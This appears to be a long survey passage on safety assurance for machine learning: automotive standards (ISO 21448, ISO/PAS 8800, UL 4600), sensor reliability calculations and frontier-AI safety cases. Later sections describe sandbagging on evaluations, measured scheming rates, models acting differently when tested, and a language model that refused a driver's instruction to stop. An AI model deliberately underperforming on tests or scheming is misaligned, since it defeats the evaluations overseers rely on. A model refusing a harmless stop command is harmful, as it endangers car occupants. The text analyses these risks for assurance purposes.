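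| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: an adult crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car brakes | Area 2: a person lies on the road, and the developers know that the detector may miss her |
| Unknown | Area 4: a pedestrian wears a hat that nobody has tested, and the detector copes | Area 3: a pedestrian wears a coat that nobody has tested, and the detector misses her |

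Engineers look for scenarios in area 3 by varying test conditions, analysing accidents and driving on real roads. When they find that the detector misses a certain coat, the scenario moves to area 2, which reduces their epistemic uncertainty but doesn't yet make the car safer. They can then retrain the detector, add a sensor or restrict where the car drives. If that works, the risk falls and the scenario moves to area 1. Varshney's definition of safety called for reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty, and this process gives engineers a procedure for doing so in a car, which the definition did not.

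"Unknown" here means unknown to the engineers. Mohseni and colleagues give images outside the training distribution as an example of unknown hazardous scenarios, but such images only partly overlap with what engineers don't know about. For example, SMIRK's training images include nobody lying down, but its developers knew and documented this, so the scenario belongs in area 2. Engineers can use the network's uncertainty estimates to detect unfamiliar images, but not to find out which scenarios are missing from their list.

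Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the number of scenarios in an area is also different from their risk. A thousand unknown scenarios that each occur once in a billion hours add up to one dangerous event in a million hours. A single scenario that occurs once in 10,000 hours carries a hundred times their combined risk if the harm is equally severe.

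Conditions can also coincide more often than they would by chance. Suppose low sun blinds the camera in 2 percent of driving hours and children cross the road in 1 percent. If the two are independent, they coincide in 0.02 percent of hours. If half of the crossings happen in that low sun, because children walk to school just after sunrise, the figure is 0.5 percent, or 25 times as high. ISO 21448 requires developers to take such dependence into account. Reichenbächer and colleagues, from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, want to measure it with data from customers' cars.

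Area 3 is the hardest to assess because scenarios that nobody has seen can't be counted. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but provides no measure of how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are.

Statisticians can estimate how often new kinds of event will turn up, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 50 kinds of hazardous scenario each occurred exactly once in 10,000 hours of driving, the estimate is 50 new kinds per 10,000 hours, or one every 200 hours. If only one kind had occurred once, the estimate would be one new kind in 10,000 hours. This helps developers decide when to stop testing, but it holds only for more driving of the same sort, and only if someone notices each new scenario. ISO 21448 therefore also requires developers to plan how they will monitor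 cars after release.

### UL 4600, AMLAS and ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO 21448 did not specify how to combine all this evidence into an argument for a car without a driver. Koopman led work on a standard for that argument, which UL published as *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600) on 1 April 2020. It requires a safety case and includes long lists of prompts, which are topics the case must consider. Underwriters Laboratories quoted Koopman describing it as "a set of requirements and safety lessons learned". The third edition added self-driving trucks in 2023.

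The prompts are a partial remedy for confirmation bias. If the list includes people crossing away from crosswalks, a team that would rather not think about them has to explain how it dealt with them. But the list can only contain dangers somebody has already thought of. Under UL 4600, an assessor judges the quality of the argument. The standard sets no pass mark for the car, and Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* stresses that it is not a test.

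AMLAS, which York researchers published in 2021, is narrower and more detailed. It covers a single learned component in six stages: defining its role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and installing it in the system. For each stage, it provides a template for part of the safety case and lists the evidence to collect. Borg and colleagues used it for SMIRK's safety case. AMLAS starts from safety requirements already derived for the whole system, so it does not help engineers decide how many missed pedestrians are acceptable.

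ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers AI in functional safety across all industries. It sorts AI technologies into those that can meet existing safety standards, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. As a technical report, it offers guidance and contains no requirements that a company could be certified against.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and a battery estimator

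Later in 2024, ISO published a more specific document for carmakers, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It covers learned components from the first requirements to their use on the road. Engineers apply it together with ISO 26262 and, for systems with complex sensors such as cameras, ISO 21448.

In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) worked through the process for a network that estimates the charge in an electric car's battery. Nobody can measure the charge directly, so the network calculates it from voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

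The engineers first decide which document applies to each part. ISO 26262 still covers the car as a whole and every ordinary program, including one that prepares the network's inputs. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system around it. Skoglund and colleagues added a simple monitor, covered by ISO 26262, that checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate before the battery overheats.

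The next step is to assign safety requirements to the AI system. The monitor can take over many of them, but only for failures it can stop. It might not catch an estimate that is stuck at a plausible value, so the network keeps some safety requirements of its own.

The estimator's training data must represent the conditions in which the battery will operate, and the developers must keep checking this as batteries age. The network in the case study was trained on only six mixed discharge cycles and worked well at 25°C. Its training data included no charging cycles, although overcharging was the main danger. Skoglund and colleagues believed their results were still illustrative, partly because a wrong estimate at the end of a discharge affects the charging that follows.

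The developers then test the model and analyse its errors. Skoglund and colleagues simulated faults in which one bit of an input is stuck at 0 or 1. Each input is a 64-bit number scaled to between 0 and 1. If the voltage is 0.4 and the eleventh bit sticks at 1, the stored value becomes 1.6. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by the current and then the temperature. Bits stuck at 0 changed the temperature values more than the other inputs, but the temperature faults affected the estimates least, so engineers could not have predicted the effect from the changes in the inputs alone.

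These tests measure robustness in the software engineers' sense, since 1.6 is not a valid input and a simple range check would catch it. They reveal little about a cold or ageing battery, which would produce valid but unfamiliar inputs. Skoglund and colleagues also left testing the monitor for later. If the monitor reads the voltage from the same sensor as the network, one stuck sensor could give both the same wrong reading.

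For the last phase, operation, ISO/PAS 8800 calls for continuous monitoring and for new approval of any modified AI system before it returns to the road, as Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Developers who retrain a network every month would therefore need a new approval each time.

### Comparison with the earlier recommendations

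By 2024, the new documents had adopted much of what Salay and his colleagues had asked for in 2017 and 2018:

| Recommendation | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Count harm without a malfunction as a hazard, including harm from misuse | Adopted in ISO 21448 |
| Look for faults peculiar to learned components | Adopted: ISO/PAS 8800 includes a safety analysis of the model and its data |
| Specify the training data | Adopted: ISO/PAS 8800 links each AI safety requirement to requirements on the data |
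| Require fault tolerance | Adopted: ISO/PAS 8800 covers designs that control and limit failures |
| State the intent of each technique | Partly adopted: ISO/PAS 8800 defines safety-related properties, but the old list in ISO 26262 remains |
| Write partial specifications | Changed: the example by Abbaspour and colleagues uses numerical limits |
| Derive a maximum error rate from the ASIL | Not adopted: ISO/PAS 8800 starts from targets set elsewhere |
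| Use machine learning only in individual components | Absent from the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 |

Abbaspour and colleagues, at the chip maker Qualcomm, turn a partial specification into a numerical limit. Their example is a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned component checks whether the car is on a motorway, and it might confuse the motorway with a road alongside. Salay and Czarnecki would have required that small errors in the satellite position never affect the answer. Abbaspour and colleagues require that errors of up to 5 metres reduce the component's accuracy by less than 1 percent. Developers can test this limit on a sample, but it no longer rules out any particular mistake.

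The example also shows why ISO 21448 changes which components get attention. Under ISO 26262, the hazard gets only the lowest rating, QM, because the driver is responsible for using the system on the right road. ISO 21448 still calls for an assessment of the remaining risk, since a collision could cause severe injuries and the driver might not prevent it.

### From a target for the car to a target for the network

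Abbaspour and colleagues require their component to be right at least 99 percent of the time and wrong no more than once in ten hours. The second limit is much stricter. At five answers a second, the component gives 180,000 answers in ten hours, so the first limit would allow 1,800 errors and the second allows one.

Abbaspour and colleagues give an example target for the whole car of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the component meets the car's target only if no more than one error in 1,000 leads to an undesired event. They propose to measure the resulting risk in tests and tighten the requirements if it is too high. This is sensible, but the initial requirements are therefore little more than a guess.

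Werling and colleagues mainly criticize ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already turned an acceptable risk for the car into error rates for its components. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are supposed to help them do this, but ISO 26262 has no suitable method for components that will always make some errors, and ISO 21448 gives only vague guidance.

Cars that drivers supervise can largely avoid the problem. A lane-keeping system might steer so sharply that no driver could correct it, but a simple program can limit the steering force. The driver can handle the remaining errors, so a rate of, say, one in 1,000 hours is acceptable, and road tests can check it. At Level 3, where the driver may look away, the detectors themselves have to be far more reliable.

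BMW faced this problem with its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling and colleagues describe the method in an invented example with a camera, a radar and a laser scanner. The car brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. To allow for the small sample, the engineers estimate each sensor's miss rate as (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2):

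p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002, p₃ = 3/1002

If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

To get the same estimate by testing the whole car, the engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a miss, which is about 100 times as much data as they need when they measure the sensors separately.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for this first calculation. If heavy spray blinds two sensors at once in one encounter out of 10,000, the probability of a miss is about ten times the calculated figure. A sample of 1,000 encounters would probably contain no such case. BMW's method still improves on ISO/PAS 8800 because it gives engineers a way to calculate the targets and shows which assumptions they need to check.

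Werling and colleagues also treat both kinds of uncertainty as probabilities and do not consider the distinction between them crucial. Varshney did not adopt this Bayesian position.

### Value alignment in a few short sections

ISO/PAS 8800 also addresses whether a system pursues the goals people want it to, a concern of AI safety researchers. It defines value alignment as behaviour that is "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". In June 2026, Feakins, Habli and colleagues found in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* that ISO/PAS 8800 gives this subject only a few short sections. The document suggests adversarial testing, robustness testing, an ethical framework, a written specification of values, and reward modelling (training a model on people's judgements of its behaviour).

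This brevity matters little for a battery estimator, which has no opportunity to pursue a wrong goal. It matters more for the systems that Feakins and colleagues studied, in which a large language model turns a driver's spoken request into commands for the car. The carmaker usually buys such a model from an AI company and does not control its training data. This makes many steps in ISO/PAS 8800 hard to carry out, because they require developers to trace each safety requirement to the data.

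Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, gave 30 spoken commands to an open-source system called Talk2Drive, using four different language models. One model refused an instruction to stop. AI companies train models to refuse harmful requests, but a refusal that would be harmless in a chat can be dangerous in a car. Some answers took less than 0.1 seconds, but some of the models that do better on other tasks took many seconds. A car at 15 metres per second covers 45 metres in three seconds. Newer models have since replaced those in the test, and the researchers did not estimate how often such failures occur in everyday driving. Even so, the refusal shows that carmakers have to test for such behaviour, and ISO/PAS 8800 offers little detail on how.

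### End-to-end driving

Salay and colleagues had advised against end-to-end learning in 2017, but carmakers did not wait for a standard before using it. Tesla, the best-known example, began giving customers version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software in early 2024. In that version, a neural network trained on video replaced most of the hand-written code for driving on city streets. Customers had to supervise the software.

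Tesla has argued for the safety of its systems mainly by comparing crashes per mile with national figures, as it did after the 2016 crash. This comparison is useful because it covers the whole car and doesn't require anyone to understand the network. But it measures the network and an attentive driver together, so it cannot show how safe the network would be without the driver.

BMW's calculation depends on separate sensors and programs whose error rates engineers can measure individually. A single network that turns images into steering commands has no such parts, so its developers lose the hundredfold saving in data and need tests as long as those Koopman and Wagner calculated. They can recover some of the saving by adding an independent monitor with its own sensors.

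Salay's advice against end-to-end learning was therefore reasonable given what engineers could show in 2017, and it still fairly describes how such learning weakens a safety argument. It was less useful as a prediction, because an end-to-end network may drive better than a system assembled from separate parts. A rule that excluded the network would then make the car easier to assess but more dangerous.

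### Regulation and the next ISO 26262

The law has moved closer to the safety-case approach. A United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to present a safety case and show that the car poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that manufacturers need an audited system for managing safety, must keep monitoring their cars after release, and must show that the cars drive at least as well as a competent human.

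That last requirement is stricter than matching the average driver. Crash statistics for average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car could beat the average and still be worse than a competent driver. Regulators will have to decide what a competent driver would have done in a given scenario, which they cannot do from crash statistics alone.

UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the regulation that countries apply under the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement will take longer. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) numbers the draft 185 and allows six months for objections. The UN received the text on 28 July 2026, so the period cannot end before late January 2027. A parallel text, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also requires a safety case and calls for simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, none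 of which Uber needed in order to test in Arizona in 2018.

The third edition of ISO 26262 is further away. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast a release in 2027, with changes for machine learning in the part on software and new guidance on training data. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from a company that trains engineers in these standards, puts the release in the second quarter of 2028. The update still lists the validation of machine learning, including training data, among the gaps the committees need to close.

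The current draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* repeats that the standard does not address the nominal performance of electronic systems, and this limit seems likely to remain. If the final text keeps it, a detector that works as designed but misses a pedestrian will still fall under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

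## From 2021 to 2026, safety engineering methods in AI safety research

While the standards committees worked on cars, AI safety researchers began to borrow from safety engineering, which their 2016 agendas had mostly left out. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) divided their field by how each area deals with hazards. Robustness research helps models withstand hazards, monitoring identifies them, alignment steers models towards what people value, and external safety deals with how people handle the models. Their definition of robustness covers both attacks and rare events. For example, a car should ignore a stop sign that a traffic officer is carrying upside down.

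They expected the engineers' methods to need changes. Safety methods for electromechanical hardware had not carried over to software, and they thought software methods would not carry over to machine learning. A trained network has no separate modules to examine, and a short patch will not rid it of errors. Salay and Czarnecki's scores for ISO 26262 support this only in part, since opacity ruled out about three quarters of verification but hardly any testing.

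### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, applied ordinary risk analysis to existential risks, meaning risks that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They started from an equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard stands for how severe and common a source of danger is, exposure for how far people or property are subject to it, and vulnerability for how easily it damages them. They matched each factor to a kind of AI research:

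| Factor | How a chemical plant reduces it | AI research that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Uses less dangerous chemicals | Alignment |
| Exposure | Builds far from towns | Monitoring |
| Vulnerability | Gives workers protective clothing | Robustness |

The word "hazard" changed meaning when AI safety researchers borrowed it from safety engineering. In ISO 26262, a hazard is something the car might do to people, such as failing to brake. In robustness research, it is mostly something that happens to the model, such as an attack or a strange image. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, use "safety" for the harm a system may do to its surroundings and "security" for the harm its surroundings may do to it. By these definitions, much robustness research is closer to security.

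Hendrycks and Mazeika's equation also has a more limited use than the ratings in ISO 26262, which are used to determine an ASIL. Its multiplication sign only means that the factors interact, so the equation can be used to sort research but doesn't produce a number or a requirement.

In a second version, they divided the risk by people's ability to cope with an accident. After an existential catastrophe that ability is zero, so the risk has no limit. Taken literally, this makes a system with a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe no worse than one with a chance of one in a million. A separate measure, "nines of reliability", restores the difference. If *p* is the probability of success, the number of nines is

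k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

Reliability can be counted in nines, so a success rate of 90 percent has one nine and 99.99 percent has four. Each extra nine makes a failure ten times rarer. The 93 percent that SMIRK's requirements set comes to about 1.15 nines. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that no number of nines is enough for existential risks, because humanity cannot tolerate even one failure. Unlike ISO 26262, their scheme has no targets at which a developer may stop, and nobody can directly measure the nines for an event that has never happened.

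### How much of the research concerns robustness

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the literature to see whether AI safety research was mainly about existential risk. They searched two databases up to 1 November 2023, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of the 2,783 papers they found, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group covered noise and outliers, such as wrong labels and corrupted images. Adversarial attacks ranked sixth, and changing distributions, the problem that Varshney and Amodei's group had both singled out in 2016, ranked seventh. In a later article, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote that about two thirds of the papers propose or test concrete remedies and that a very small share are explicitly about extinction.

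Three of the eight types therefore concern robustness, including the largest. But the search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it was bound to find many papers on robustness. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out papers that apply only to one narrow field, which may have excluded work on cars. They left out most preprints and forum posts too, where AI safety researchers publish a great deal. The review is good evidence that peer-reviewed work on AI safety is varied, but it can't show how much of the whole field's effort goes into robustness.

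Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, tried to connect distributional shift with safety more precisely. They paired causes of shift with safety problems. In some pairs, a method for handling the shift also helps with the safety problem. In others, each problem can be restated as the other, so methods for either one can be used on the other.

One of the two-way pairs joins individual selection bias with data pruning. Individual selection bias is the covariate shift of *Concrete Problems*, where only the mix of inputs changes. In data pruning, developers train on a small part of their data and want the model to do well on all of it. In both, a model trained on one distribution has to perform on another, so the connection is mathematical and not just verbal. Reweighting can be used for both, as can distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises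 the worst loss over a set of distributions. The latter method resembles Varshney's rules but does not compare each model with the best achievable one. In the earlier example with daylight and dusk, it would select model C, while Varshney's rules select B.

The two tasks still differ in what the developers know. Someone who prunes a million images to 100,000 has the other 900,000 and can check the result against them. A carmaker entering a new country has no images from there to check against, and Varshney considered distributional shift a safety problem because of this missing knowledge.

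This pair also uses the word "safety" broadly. Liu and colleagues connect data pruning to "AI democracy", because cheaper training lets more researchers study and scrutinise large models. Their other headings are security, fairness and trustworthiness. Cheaper training may eventually help safety, but it does not reduce the risk of harm from a particular system in the way an engineer would require.

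### Safety cases for frontier models

In 2024, AI safety researchers began working on safety cases for frontier models, general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of their time. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) described four kinds of argument for increasingly powerful systems. An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument holds that the measures around the system would prevent one. A trustworthiness argument holds that the system would behave well even though it could do great harm. A deference argument relies on credible AI advisers' judgement that the system is safe.

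AI companies already had safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the precautions to take beyond them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explained that a safety case would add an argument about one specific system. That argument has to justify the framework as well as show that the company followed it. If a model stays below every threshold, the developer still has to argue that models below those thresholds are safe enough.

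Their illustrative limit was a less than one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the formula used for Koopman and Wagner's problem, demonstrating this through operation alone would take about 30 million years without such an event, so other evidence is needed. A larger fleet shortens the test for cars, but running more copies of an AI system would not, because the limit applies to all the copies together.

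### From a claim about hacking to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks. It is a template without real results. One branch runs as follows:

| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| Objective | The model poses no unacceptable risk |
| Risk domain | It poses no unacceptable cyber risk |
| Type of attack | It poses no unacceptable risk through conventional attacks |
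| Risk model | It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacking critical infrastructure |
| Proxy tasks | It cannot do so on two sets of exercises, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them |
| Evaluation | In a specified test, its score stayed below the apprentice's |

The exercises are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. A program can grade them. The evidence at the bottom is the scores and an independent review of how the evaluators obtained them.

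The developers have to justify each step down by showing that they chose the right attackers and targets, that the exercises resemble real attacks, and that the pass mark matches what apprentices can do. Goemans and colleagues recommended testing the easiest attacks, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is reasonable for skill but less so for scale, because a model that is no use to a beginner might let an expert run a hundred attacks at once. The researchers left this problem to further research.

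The developers also have to show that the test drew out everything the model can do. Suppose apprentices solve 16 of 40 exercises. The model solves 10 with simple prompts, so the claim holds, but it solves 18 after the evaluators give it a web browser and train it on similar exercises, which makes the claim false. The model's underlying abilities may have barely changed between the two tests. Goemans and colleagues therefore wanted evaluators to keep improving their methods until further effort brought little gain, and to set cautious thresholds in case an attacker had better data.

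They recorded objections to their own argument as "defeaters", a device Bloomfield and Rushby use against confirmation bias. One defeater is that a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to choose exercises the model does badly on. Two claims have no support: that the developers considered every relevant aspect of the exercises, and that they considered every important reason a test might underrate the model.

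Goemans and colleagues treated each claim as true or false but suggested adding probabilities, which could change the conclusion considerably. If the case depends on six independent claims and the developers are 90 percent sure of each, they can be only 53 percent sure that all six are true. To be 95 percent sure of all six, they would need to be slightly more than 99 percent sure of each.

The branch for new types of attack is weaker. Its evidence is that the company will watch for such attacks, revise the safety case and withdraw the model if necessary. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, objected that the template attaches this evidence to a claim with no argument in between. This is a substantive fault, because monitoring may limit the damage from a new attack but is not evidence that the model cannot help with one, and nobody can withdraw a model whose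 parameters are already public.

### Comparison with a car's safety case

SMIRK's safety case applies to a country road in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, anyone with a free account can use the frontier model for almost any purpose. Newer cars fall between the two. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) planned a safety case for end-to-end driving and accepted that the car's operating conditions were too varied to test exhaustively. But even on an unfamiliar road, a car has a known job and can hurt people in only a few ways.

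A carmaker can also count crashes and near misses. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit on risk because converting test scores into a probability of catastrophe would have implied more precision than anyone could achieve. Buhl and colleagues' limit of one in ten million is an example of a possible target, but the hacking exercises could not establish that a model meets it.

Regulators and standards committees help decide how much risk a car may pose, but Feakins and colleagues noted in 2026 that frontier AI still had no established standards from which to derive safety requirements. They suggested the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop adding precautions when further ones would cost grossly more than they are worth. They thought this would help with harms so severe that any chance of them seems unacceptable. It helps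 only if someone puts a finite value on the harm, because no precaution against an unlimited harm would be too expensive and the company could never stop.

The largest difference is that a capable general model, unlike a pedestrian detector, might recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. More testing would not help, because every additional result would have the same bias. Goemans and colleagues proposed training the model on the test tasks, reasoning that it would struggle to hide abilities that training rewards it for using. They conceded that this fails if the training examples are poor. They also thought sandbagging very unlikely in the models of 2024, but that judgement may not hold for the far stronger models of 2026.

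The same doubt applies to evidence of good behaviour. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced a model's scheming, or covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. They treat the remainder as a residual risk that the developer may accept. An engineer could treat a worn brake part this way only because it wears at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring it, whereas a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

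### Engineers' objections and the replies

In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby, who had worked on safety cases for decades, compared AI companies' frameworks with the way engineers develop flight controls. They traced modern aircraft accidents to the software's requirements, where engineers had overlooked a hazard or failed to deal with it, and attributed none to a failure to verify the software against those requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the hazard was a single faulty sensor. The AI frameworks they examined concentrated on testing and adjusting models. They compared relying on such adjustments to "the fox guarding the henhouse", and wanted independent guards around the model.

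Hazards depend on where people use a system, and the developer of a general model does not know where that will be. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed borrowing the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a car is designed to drive. Khlaaf argued that without such limits, a model has too many possible uses for its risks to be evaluated. Buhl and colleagues argued instead that a safety case need not be restricted to a specific use. Their position fits how companies release models, but it leaves the developer with a much longer list of hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby suggested a compromise, in which developers analyse a few representative applications in detail.

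A year later, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, went further and urged people to engineer systems that use AI safely instead of trying to align AI models. This is good advice for a car, where a simple program can check the distance ahead, but it is harder to follow for a model that writes software or conducts research. Bloomfield and Rushby noted that correctness is difficult to specify for such work and that the checker would probably need AI too. An AI checker has many of the same weaknesses as the model it checks, so making the model itself behave well still seems worth the effort.

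Feakins and colleagues objected mainly to timing. In engineering, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service, whereas safety cases for frontier AI mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues wrote that an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash when tested. In their own outline, a developer would use evidence from the choice of training data onwards to support the claim that a model cannot help build weapons. Goemans and colleagues had agreed that earlier decisions matter but covered only deployment, and Buhl and colleagues had mentioned that some industries start before development. The disagreement is therefore more about emphasis than principle, but it matters in practice because a developer who finds a dangerous ability only after training has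 fewer ways to remove it.

Some AI safety researchers doubted the whole approach. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt thought safety cases harmed people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues replied that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. Their reply addresses his concern about evidence better than his concern about reasoning, since a company arguing that its own product is safe is tempted to reason in its own favor, whether it works in AI or in a traditional safety-critical industry.

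The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports safety cases but thought it was not yet possible to build full ones for models much more advanced than those of the time. Feakins and colleagues, citing a 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. This is evidence of what the companies planned, but it does not establish that either has based a release decision in 2026 on a safety case. The system cards that companies publish with new models contain test results and describe safeguards. To turn a system card into a safety case, a company would also have to argue that the results show the release is safe enough, and state what would prove the argument wrong.
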